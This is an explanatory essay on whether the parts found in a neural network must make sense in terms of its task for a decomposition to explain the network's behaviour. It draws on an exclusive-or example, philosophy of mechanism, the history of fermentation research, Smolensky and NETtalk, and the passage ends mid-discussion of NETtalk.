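# Must the parts of a neural network make sense for a decomposition to explain its behaviour?

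## What does it mean to explain a network by taking it apart?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Engineers choose the overall design and the training procedure, which then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program produces the right outputs. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained program turns an input into an output, and for most networks nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves taking it apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the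 parts interact, and then testing them.

A mechanic who takes an engine apart finds pistons and valves, and can see how each helps turn the wheels. Researchers who take a network apart find numbers, which they can group into parts in endlessly many ways, and it is unclear whether a grouping has to make sense to anyone in order to explain what the network does.

### Units, layers and directions

The smallest working piece of a network is the unit, often called a neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (the weight), adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The result is the unit's activation. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with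 0. For example, a unit might have weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its total is 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) explain in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output layer should produce, but not what the layers in between should do. The learning procedure determines that, and it need not favour a division of labour that a human would recognise.

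The activations of a layer with, say, 500 units are a list of 500 numbers, which specify a point in a 500-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, defined by each unit's share. The layer's activity along a direction is the sum of its units' activations, each multiplied by that unit's share. A single unit corresponds to the direction in which its own share is 1 and every other unit's share is 0.

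Besides units and directions, a part can be a circuit, which is a group of components together with the connections that carry information between them. A part can also be a piece of the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides the weights into components that sum to the original network.

### Behaviour, task and mechanism

Here, a network's behaviour means the pattern of inputs and outputs that an explanation is meant to account for. Its task is what someone describes it as doing, and the same behaviour can fit more than one task. For example, a language model that continues "23 + 45 =" with "68" is both predicting the next word and adding two numbers. A part that keeps track of a carried digit seems a natural step in addition but a rather odd one in predicting words.

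Philosophers of science have developed an account of mechanisms as organised parts whose activities together produce a phenomenon. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists find mechanisms, and Ylikoski sets out their scheme in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*. Structural decomposition is bottom-up and divides the system into component parts, while functional decomposition is top-down and divides the task into simpler operations that together perform it. Localization joins the two by assigning an operation to a part. In an animal, the structural parts might be regions of tissue. In a network, structural decomposition means picking out parts by their form, geometry or statistics before assigning them functions.

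Nineteenth-century phrenologists localized whole capacities in single regions of the brain. Ylikoski, following Bechtel and Richardson, observes that even a correct assignment of this kind identifies *what* produces an effect but not *how*. The region's workings still need to be explained. An explanation has to break the capacity into simpler operations and locate each one. Localization can still succeed when those locations are scattered or when one part serves several capacities.

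Several writers have applied the scheme to AI. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using tools that include functional decomposition and localization. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies both tools to networks that recognise images. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) goes further and measures a system's interpretability by how extensively it supports localization.

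In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel summarises his own view and uses "decomposition" to mean starting from the overall activity and identifying the component tasks it requires. *Getting over Atomism* describes biologists who start from distinct parts and try to determine what each contributes. Researchers often study neural networks in this second way, because the parts are readily available but nobody has a list of the operations. The risk is that a researcher who starts with the wrong parts may find no operation that fits any of them.

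### Why single units make poor parts

Early researchers began with the most obvious parts, the units, and found that many respond strongly to things with no apparent connection, a property called polysemanticity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a unit as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it strongly active and interfering with its activity changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between words) are also polysemantic, and whole layers seem too coarse to be the network's natural divisions.

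The leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes the property in the world that it represents. The features in superposition are the internal ones, each representing a different property.

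An invented example shows how the packing could work. Suppose a layer of two units has to record whether a text is in French, whether it contains a date, and whether it is about cooking. A French text produces the activations (1, 0), a text with a date (0, 1), and a text about cooking (0.7, 0.7). We measure the activity along each of these three directions and count a property as present when the result exceeds 0.8. A cooking text scores 0.98 along its own direction and 0.7 along each of the others, so it is read correctly, as are texts with only one of the other properties. Two units can therefore represent three features, but the first unit is active for both French and cooking, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. Combinations can also cause errors. A French text with a date gives (1, 1), which scores 1.4 along the cooking direction, so it is wrongly counted as being about cooking.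 The scheme works well only if the properties seldom occur together. This interference is much milder in a space of many dimensions, because such a space has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles.

Superposition would explain polysemanticity, but it is not the only possible explanation. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis about large language models, not an established fact. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which units became polysemantic even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

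Many researchers have stopped using units as the parts and look for better directions instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The resulting decomposition is structural, because training rewards accurate sums with few terms, regardless of what any direction does for the task.

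### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of network unit, cannot compute it. Switching on the second input must raise the output if the first is off and lower it if the first is on. A perceptron cannot do both, because it uses a weighted sum in which the second input has one fixed weight.

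Two layers can. The following network comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, with x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden units, and y for the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ detects when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 if both inputs are on, so in that case it is 0. This is a functional decomposition (count, detect the double case, correct the count) together with a localization of each operation. It also supports predictions about interventions, which are deliberate changes to a part made to see what happens to the behaviour. If h₂ triggers the correction, holding it at 0 should leave the count uncorrected. When h₂ is held at 0, the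 outputs do become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network now adds its inputs.

We can also describe the same hidden layer using two directions that mix the units, u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂, instead of the units themselves. The output is then y = −0.5u + 1.5v.

| x₁ | x₂ | u | v | y = −0.5u + 1.5v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

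No weight in the network has changed, and the new description is as exact as the old one. Half of it is easy to read, since v is 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is the ordinary logical "or". The other half, u, is harder to interpret because its values are 0, 1, 1 and 3. v adds 1.5 to the output when any input is on, and u subtracts 0.5 if one is on and 1.5 if both are. A patient reader can follow this, but hardly anyone would propose it as a way of finding out whether exactly one input is on.

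So exactness is not enough to show that a decomposition explains the network, since any two directions that do not lie along the same line would give an equally exact formula for y. Counting parts does not help either. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* requires that the components of a decomposition sum to the original weights and that as few of them as possible reproduce the behaviour. If we apply those two tests to this hidden layer, the descriptions tie, with two parts each and no error. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the point on a larger scale in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, arguing that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that the result would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a given context.

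ReLU acts on each unit separately, and Barez and colleagues note that this singles out the unit axes from all other directions, giving the layer what they call a privileged basis. The network computes h₁ and h₂, whereas u and v appear only when an observer combines them. This difference is real and may be a reason to prefer the units, but it concerns how the numbers arise. The output is a weighted sum, which can be written equally well using any two such directions. Directions that run across both units, such as v, can also make sense. Pairing v with h₂ gives y = v − h₂, which means "at least one, but not both", a clear definition of exclusive-or.

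The example is simpler than real cases. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose the weights by hand, and they warn that training would usually not find such a clean solution. A reader can make sense of even an awkward part like u by checking all four possible inputs, but a large model has too many possible inputs to check.

### Three requirements

Whether anything is wrong with u, and what, depends on what the parts of an explanation must be like. We distinguish three answers to that question. The literature has no settled names for them, so ours are working labels. We test each answer in later sections.

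According to the *vocabulary requirement*, we must be able to describe each part in the terms used to describe the task, which here is to say whether exactly one input is on. h₁, h₂ and v pass because "how many are on", "both are on" and "at least one is on" all use those terms. u may also pass, since we can describe it in the same terms as the number of inputs that are on, plus one more if both are. A defender of the requirement will want to exclude descriptions contrived to fit a part, but must then say how simple or natural a description has to be. Otherwise the requirement excludes nothing in a network this small, because we can describe any part by listing its value for each combination of inputs.

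The *contribution requirement* drops the condition on vocabulary. A person must be able to follow, in whatever terms, how each part's activity helps to perform the task. Something like it lies behind Rabiza's complaint that single units, though their arithmetic is simple, do not show in isolation how they contribute to the behaviour of the whole. This requirement is stricter than the first about roles, since a person who knows that h₂ detects the double case must also see why the output subtracts it twice. With some work, u and v might meet this standard. They do worse if each part must make sense on its own, as Ylikoski requires on the ground that localization presupposes parts whose functions are intelligible in isolation. Taken alone, u is a strange number, and it has a role only alongside v, as the amount by which v overshoots.

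The *causal requirement* is weaker. The parts must produce the behaviour, and changing them must have the predicted effects, but nobody has to understand their role. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this requirement by defining understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. Here u qualifies. If the experimenter removes u while holding v fixed, the formula correctly predicts the network's outputs of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, though removing u means forcing h₂ below zero, to a value that no ReLU produces by itself. Few people would accept a weaker requirement, since an understandable account of parts that don't produce the behaviour doesn't explain it. The dispute is over whether an explanation needs anything more.

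## Why would the parts have to make sense in terms of the task?

Before today's neural networks existed, philosophers and scientists already wanted the parts in explanations of organisations, machines and minds to be more than real causes. They had two different reasons. Some wanted parts that a researcher could study one at a time, and others wanted parts whose jobs add up to the job of the whole. The parts of a well-made engine meet both requirements, so arguments for the two are easy to confuse.

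### Parts to study one at a time

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued for separable parts in a 1962 essay. He called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. His example, summarised in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Suppose heat passes a hundred times more easily between cubicles in the same room than between rooms. If a temperature difference between two neighbouring cubicles halves every four minutes, a difference between two rooms takes nearly seven hours to halve. After an hour, anyone studying the flow between rooms can ignore the cubicles and use one average temperature per room.

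Simon thought that this structure is largely why people can understand complex systems, and that important systems without it may be largely beyond our understanding. But a system can be nearly decomposable even if none of its parts has a function in a task. No cubicle performs a step in evening out the temperature. The temperature evens out because each cubicle passes heat to its neighbours.

David Marr, who studied vision, applied a similar idea to computation. *Sculpting the space of actions* (Keestra, 2014) quotes his principle of modular design, under which a large computation splits into parts "as nearly independent of one another as the overall task allows". Marr's parts do have jobs, because he is splitting up a task. He expected them because, without modules, a small change in one place upsets many others, so neither an engineer nor evolution could easily improve the system.

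That reason is weaker for a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together, according to each one's effect on the final error. Modules may still appear, and Keestra points out that modularity is often the result of learning and not its starting point. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel describes a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) built from three small networks and a fourth that chose which of them would respond. The system had to report either the identity of a letter or its location. During training, a network without hidden units took over location and one with hidden units took over identity. The engineers had supplied the separate networks but had not assigned them these tasks.

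### Parts whose jobs add up

The best-known statement of the second wish is in Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins explains a system's capacity by breaking it down into other capacities and showing how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the first. For example, an assembly line can build a complicated product because each station does something simple and the stations work in the right order.

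For Cummins, such an analysis becomes more interesting as the analysing capacities become less sophisticated than the capacity analysed, as they differ from it more in type, and as the organisation connecting them becomes more complex. Saying that a factory makes cars because each of its departments makes some of the cars would explain very little. The condition about type makes the vocabulary requirement harder to meet, because the more a part's capacity differs from the task, the less likely the task's own terms are to describe it.

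Cummins thought that a task can be analysed without analysing the parts of the system that performs it. In a later example of his, quoted in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* (Atkinson, 1998), a person's capacity to multiply 27 by 32 breaks down into capacities such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1. These belong to the whole person, and as far as anyone knows, no component of the person has them. Cummins concludes that the analysis does not seem to constrain an account of the person's components at all. By the same reasoning, a correct list of the steps in a network's task need not match the network's parts.

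John Haugeland (1978) called an explanation systematic if it accounts for an ability by the organised cooperation of parts with different jobs, as a mechanic's explanation of an engine does. Other explanations rely on how the parts are arranged. A bundle of optical fibres carries a picture because each fibre carries one point of light and the fibres keep their positions. Every fibre does the same thing, so we can explain this without dividing the task into different operations.

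### A rule of thumb that can fail

Bechtel and Richardson brought these ideas together in *Discovering Complexity*, published in 1993 and again in 2010. They present decomposition and localization as heuristics that guide research and sometimes mislead it. Their historical cases contain what they call choice points, where biologists could have made different choices and arrived at different models.

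In Bechtel's summary, researchers usually begin by assigning a task to one part. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Later researchers often find feedback between the areas, and then the parts only need to be independent enough for someone to say what each one does. Heavy interconnection alone does not prevent this. The macaque visual system has 32 regions with roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of all the possible ones, yet researchers think that some regions process colour and others shape or movement.

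A neural network may be harder to divide, because its units all do much the same thing and perhaps none of them does anything recognisable as a step of the task. *Discovering Complexity*, which gave researchers the words "decomposition" and "localization", has a chapter on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks. According to the blurb of the 1993 edition, Bechtel and Richardson think the assumption that nature is decomposable is sometimes false. The classic response to a system that seemed not to be decomposable was to give up on mechanisms and only describe its behaviour accurately. The book also allows for a response that mathematical modelling has since made possible, which is to explain the behaviour by interactions between simple components without localizing a function in each.

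In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Christopher Green objects that connectionist models contain dozens or hundreds of units, with up to thousands of connections, that match nothing known in the mind. In the older psychological models he reviews, each theoretical entity represents something in particular and has its own supporting evidence. Half of his objection no longer applies when we are explaining the network itself, because its units certainly exist, but it is still unclear what they do.

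A network may also look indivisible only because we haven't found the right way to divide it. *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes image networks in which one layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. Its author takes this layer-by-layer construction as evidence against calling the result emergent.

### Four models of one neuron

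Even if a system divides into parts, researchers still have to find the right ones. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes Bechtel, have not said what makes some parts the right ones. She observes that almost any system has an enormous range of true models with organised parts that change in regular ways, but only a handful of these models seem to explain anything.

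Her example is a nerve cell that releases chemical messengers at one end when, and only when, messengers reach it at the other. In the textbook model, arriving messengers open channels in the cell's membrane, and sodium rushes in. The resulting electrical change opens further channels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. Franklin-Hall then constructs three bad rivals:

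- One replaces the opening of the first channels with a slight vibration of the membrane. The vibration always accompanies the arrival of messengers but has no effect on what follows.
- Another divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The causes are real, but the "quarter-neurons" are arbitrary.
- The last describes the movements of the cell's atoms. Its parts are natural enough, but far too small.

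The new mechanists have standards meant to exclude such models, and Franklin-Hall tests the quarter-neuron against their standards for parts. Carl Craver proposed that a real component should be detectable by several independent methods, that manipulating it should change other things, that it should exist under normal conditions, and that it should have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall replies that no instrument detects components as such. An electron micrograph records the density of material in different regions, and the scientist decides how to divide it into components. Quarter-neurons also meet two of the other standards, since they exist in healthy cells and manipulating one affects the next.

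Stability is more promising, because a quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it does. But requiring the greatest possible stability would favour the particles of basic physics over proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall therefore tries a more moderate version, in which a part must keep its relevant properties under all the conditions in which the whole keeps its behaviour. The quarter-neuron meets this requirement, because only the properties that underpin the behaviour count, and it can pass on the signal for as long as the cell can.

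Craver's most elaborate test, mutual manipulability, requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that triggering the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too, as does the awkward direction u in the exclusive-or network, since changing u alters the output and changing the inputs alters u. The new mechanists could instead accept whatever parts scientists use, but Franklin-Hall compares that to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as one.

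### Would a link to the task pick out the right parts?

The contribution requirement offers an answer to Franklin-Hall because it is a test of what parts do for the task. It excludes the atomic model, since nobody could follow how each atom's movement helps the cell relay a signal. It also fits her own view that mechanisms and their components are well defined only relative to some behaviour, which people have to pick out, so a division that suits one behaviour may be useless for another.

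Requiring the parts to make sense in terms of the task works much less well for the quarter-neuron. The cell relays a signal, and each quarter relays it a quarter of the way. That description is intelligible and uses the task's own vocabulary, unlike "sodium channel". Cummins's conditions do count against this decomposition, because each part does the same job as the whole over a shorter distance. But they don't rule out the atomic model, whose parts are far simpler than the whole and very different from it. Neither standard identifies the idle vibration, which can be found only with a causal test.

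| Model | Can a person follow each part's role? | Are the parts' capacities simpler and different in type? | Do the parts produce the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and ions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membrane vibration | Only apparently | Yes | No |
| Quarter-neurons | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Atoms | No | Yes | Yes |

Together, the three standards rule out every model except the textbook one, but this result depends on how the parts are described. Someone could redescribe the first quarter-neuron as a detector, the middle two as a cable and the last as a dispenser. The chunks would then have different jobs, each simpler than the whole, and would seem almost acceptable, even though their boundaries had not moved. A defender of the standards could reply that this description is too generous, but would then need an account of which descriptions are natural. Franklin-Hall similarly says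 that ruling out odd properties would need an account of good ones. Requiring a link to the task therefore removes some bad models but does not determine where the boundaries between parts should go.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for intelligible parts therefore cannot rest on their being the only way to choose a decomposition. It has to come from what an explanation is. Put together from the writers above, the argument runs:

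1. An explanation of a behaviour shows how the network produces it, and not just which outputs follow from which inputs.
2. To show this, it must divide the task into simpler operations and assign each one to a part.
3. Nobody can assign an operation to a part whose activity makes no sense in terms of the task.
4. So a decomposition that contains such a part does not explain the behaviour.

The first premise is hard to deny. A table of inputs and outputs for exclusive-or is complete and correct, but it only describes the behaviour to be explained. Defenders of the causal requirement can accept the premise, because they also look inside the network.

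The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is not true of every system. The explanation of why the building reaches an even temperature assigns no operation to any cubicle. Explaining the fibre bundle requires no list of different operations, and the steps in multiplying 27 by 32 may not belong to any part of the person. The exclusive-or network is plainly unlike the building, because its two units do different things and the output depends on the difference. The examples show only that a researcher has to find out whether a network divides its task among its parts, and cannot assume that it must do so for anything to be explained.

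Whether the third premise is true depends on what "in terms of the task" means. If it means in the task's vocabulary, the premise is false. For example, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, has weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. Bechtel points out that we describe the arms in terms of centrifugal force, and then take a further step to connect their movement with the control of speed. He makes a similar case from the history of research on fermentation. If the phrase means only that someone can say what the part contributes, the premise is true almost by definition, because assigning an operation to a part means saying what it contributes. The premise should also allow parts that make sense only together, as u and v do.

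Even where the second premise holds, an unintelligible part can mean very different things. Suppose a researcher divides the exclusive-or network into h₁, which counts the active inputs, and a remainder that turns the counts 0, 1 and 2 into the outputs 0, 1 and 0. If nobody knows how the remainder works, the behaviour is largely unexplained, because the hard part is explaining why two active inputs give the same output as none, and that happens entirely in the remainder. Finding h₂ inside the remainder supplies the missing step.

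The direction u leaves no such gap. A researcher knows exactly how u arises and how it affects the output. All that is missing is an easy view of why these numbers amount to exclusive-or. Even in a network too large for anyone to gain such a view, some philosophers would call the lack a human limitation and not a fault in the explanation. Franklin-Hall describes a position of this kind, on which the best account of a cell is the one in terms of fundamental physics, and scientists publish coarser ones perhaps only because human minds are too weak to grasp the full story at once. (Whether an explanation needs someone who understands it is a separate dispute.)

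So an unintelligible part leaves the behaviour unexplained when it hides a step that the network performs. If every step is already known in another form, the behaviour is explained, even if the part leaves the reader unsatisfied. A researcher looking at a part of a large network usually cannot tell which case applies. This is a good practical reason to keep looking for parts that make sense, but it does not establish the general conclusion in line 4.

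### The demand reaches trained networks

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook rely mainly on the practical reason. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they look for "epistemically relevant elements", a term they take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys and use for robust patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and matter to someone's purposes. The main purpose they consider is safety. They argue that nobody can test a network on every input, so people who deploy one in risky settings need to know how its parts work together in order to anticipate what it will do in new situations.

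Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. A paper label reading "phone", stuck to an apple, could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Goh and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. These units make sense in terms of the task. But the benefit Kästner and Crook claim is prediction, and parts that met only the causal requirement would be just as useful if their effects on new inputs were equally predictable.

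They and Rabiza both rely most on a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by Cammarata, Olah and colleagues (2021). The researchers synthesised images that strongly activated particular units, and sorted the units in the first five layers into families by what they seemed to respond to. They then traced the connections of one family, the curve detectors, back to the input. Simple edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors. In tests, the curve detectors responded to curves of any colour or fill, which counted against the idea that they recognise a few particular curved objects. One of the researchers also set a network's weights by hand according to this account, and the responses of the hand-set units closely resembled those of the trained ones.

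This is strong evidence that the account of the curve detectors is right, but weaker evidence about how the whole network classifies images. Knowing how a unit detects a curve does not show what the curve contributes to recognising a dog or a teapot. The circuit also has only about 50,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth of the five to six million that Rabiza gives for the full network, and it detects curves, which people already have a word for.

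Kästner and Crook respond to the worry that people may lack the right concepts for other parts. They point out that scientists regularly invent concepts, and they see little reason to expect structure so alien that nobody could understand it. The history of biology supports the first point. The second is speculative, and Rabiza is more cautious. He writes that explanatory methods frequently pick out features (properties the network responds to) that are too subtle or abstract for people to understand, because the statistics a network learns often differ from intuitive concepts.

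Rabiza's own case for better parts starts from an objection by Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that a map of a network's components would not make the network transparent, because its functional units are tiny, simple and numerous. Her objection resembles Franklin-Hall's complaint about the atomic model. Rabiza responds by moving up a level, to circuits and patterns of activation across many units. He follows the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver in calling an account that leaves out some structural detail a "mechanism sketch", and he thinks a sketch is enough for most purposes in explaining AI.

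Rabiza does not claim that suitable parts always exist. Large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on its interactions with many others, and success with small models does not guarantee that large ones can be decomposed in the same way. For networks that resist division, he recommends explanations drawn from network science, which start from the overall pattern of connections. Bechtel and Richardson described much the same alternative in 1993.

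## Must the parts be described in the same terms as the task?

Watt's governor counts against the vocabulary requirement, but an engineer designed it and knew what each piece was for. Researchers who study a trained network have no design to consult, so they must find terms for its steps as they go. Nineteenth-century chemists were in the same position when they tried to explain how yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Bechtel (2005), in *Mental Mechanisms*, traces how they described the steps in terms that were first too low-level, then too high-level, before finding terms that worked.

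### How chemists found the steps of fermentation

By the end of the eighteenth century, chemists knew that living things consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and they tried to explain fermentation as a change in these elements. In 1789 Lavoisier proposed that some of the carbon in sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the rest loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. This accounts for the sugar and the final products, but not for the steps in between. Later chemists discovered that the atoms in a compound are arranged in a structure and that many possible formulas match no real substance, so counting atoms could not show which intermediate steps were possible.

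Justus Liebig's chemistry of animals (1842) shows that a scheme with detailed formulas can still be badly wrong. Liebig claimed that all the energy for physical work comes from the breakdown of protein. Fick and Wislicenus tested this on themselves in 1866 by measuring their food, waste and work on a climb in the Swiss Alps, and their results did not support his claim.

Other chemists started from the whole sugar and broke it down with alkalis, which gave them three simpler compounds. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found by accident that yeast extract still ferments sugar after the whole cells have been removed. He thought a single enzyme did this in one reaction. Others suspected that the three compounds were intermediates, and asked whether one of them, methylglyoxal, would ferment as rapidly as sugar. This was a sensible test, since an intermediate should not take longer than sugar to become the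 final product. But "fermenting" names the whole process, so a chemist who calls one of its steps a fermentation still has to explain how that step works.

The answer came from organic chemistry, where researchers found that these compounds have small groups of atoms, such as carboxyl, hydroxyl and phosphate groups, attached to a carbon backbone, and that a reaction adds, removes or moves a whole group. For example, decarboxylation removes a carboxyl group and releases carbon dioxide, one of the two products the chemists wanted to explain. Using such operations, biochemists could work out a path from sugar to alcohol and look for evidence of each step.

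### What the case shows about vocabulary

None of these reactions is itself fermentation. Bechtel thinks the operations inside a mechanism typically differ in kind from what the whole mechanism does, because organisation allows parts to achieve together what none of them can do alone. An engineer can get a patent for arranging existing components in a new way. If chemists had insisted on describing every step in the terms used for fermentation, they would have rejected the correct account.

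One historical case cannot show that parts never share the task's terms, and Bechtel says only that they "typically" don't. Both hidden units of the exclusive-or network can be described in the task's terms. So can the steps of long addition, since adding digits and carrying are both arithmetic. The vocabulary requirement is too strong because parts share the task's terms only in some cases.

It is also not enough to describe the parts in different terms from the task. Lavoisier's elements are as unlike fermentation as molecular groups are, but they did not provide the steps from sugar to alcohol. With molecular groups, a chemist can start from the structure of sugar, apply one reaction after another and arrive at alcohol. This satisfies the contribution requirement in terms that nobody had when the search began.

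Chemists now describe fermentation as the conversion of one molecular structure into another, so the task and its steps share the same terms. A defender of the vocabulary requirement could cite this in reply, but the terms match only because chemists redescribed the task to suit the steps they had found. If researchers may always do this, the requirement cannot rule out any part in advance.

Bechtel uses the case to criticise models of the mind. He thinks symbolic models, which treat thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like symbols, make the same mistake as the chemists who asked what ferments. Newell and Simon had people talk aloud while solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and built their models from the steps people reported, so the operations inside the mind look just like the things a whole person does. Connectionist models risk the opposite mistake, because their units are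 loosely based on neurons. Bechtel suspects that mental operations belong to larger groups of neurons, just as the steps of fermentation involve groups of atoms.

Part of this criticism does not apply to artificial networks. Bechtel argues that components for processing symbols are unlikely to have evolved in species that could not yet use symbols. A language model learns from text from the start, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that some of its parts process words or grammar directly. His warning about units is more relevant, because many units in trained networks are polysemantic.

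Research on vision also suggests that a better vocabulary need not be wholly new, since researchers there could begin with everyday terms and refine them. Bechtel notes that areas of the visual cortex process roughly what one would expect, given that people see colour, shape and movement. The details are often surprising, because some areas respond to forms more complex than simple geometric shapes, and to circular as well as straight movement.

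### Smolensky's level below concepts

Seventeen years earlier, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) had defended using parts that are not described in the task's terms. He distinguished the conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level below it, where the units of a network belong. He placed the subconceptual level above the level of neurons, so Bechtel's complaint that connectionists look for operations among neurons does not quite fit him.

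Smolensky hypothesises that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He argues that if each unit stood for something like a word, and each connection for how strongly two words are associated, the network might predict how quickly people name words but could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A symbolic program gets its power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. Because a network's units perform only simple operations, Smolensky concludes that what they represent must be more complicated.

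He cites a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained in 1986 to turn English verbs into the past tense. In the terms of the task, the network changes "go" into "went". But it represents "go" as a pattern over many fine-grained properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A speaker who knows the past tense of "go" has probably never thought about any of these properties.

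For Smolensky, this change of terms is essential to the explanation. A symbolic program for playing a game has subprograms that generate and evaluate moves, so its parts are described in the same terms as the game. He compares explaining a network to explaining heat by the movement of molecules, where only the higher-level description includes temperature. On this view, a description of the network in everyday concepts is a useful approximation of the exact one, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

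The comparison with heat supports describing the parts in different terms from the task, but the molecules of a gas, like the cubicles in Simon's building, have no separate functions. If a network works the same way, researchers will need statistical laws for large numbers of units instead of a description of what each unit does.

Smolensky said he was formulating the position, not arguing for its scientific merit. In response, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, found a level between symbols and neurons "plausible enough to be worth exploring". He was more interested in the conjecture that the symbolic level cannot stand on its own, especially where intuition matters.

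Smolensky also conceded that researchers usually took the properties their units represented from existing theories and adapted them as needed. In the past-tense network, the modellers built in sound properties that linguists had already named. The example therefore shows that parts can be described in different terms from the task, but not that training produces parts nobody has words for. To find out whether it does, researchers had to examine hidden units, whose roles nobody assigns.

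### What the clusters in NETtalk explain

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, examined the hidden units of NETtalk, a network they had trained to turn spelling into sounds. The network received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. It needed the other six as context because English spelling is irregular: the "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". A version with 120 hidden units gave the right sound for 98% of the letters in a list of 1,000 common words, and for 77% in a dictionary of about 20,000 words before any further training.

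The standard version of NETtalk had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights could store about 80,000 bits, whereas the dictionary required nearly two million. The network could not have memorised the dictionary, so it had to use regularities in the spelling. A few hidden units were easy to interpret, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

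They therefore studied patterns across the whole hidden layer. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged each hidden unit's activation over all cases of that pairing, which gave a list of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure then joined the most similar lists into groups, and similar groups into larger ones, until all the lists formed a single tree.

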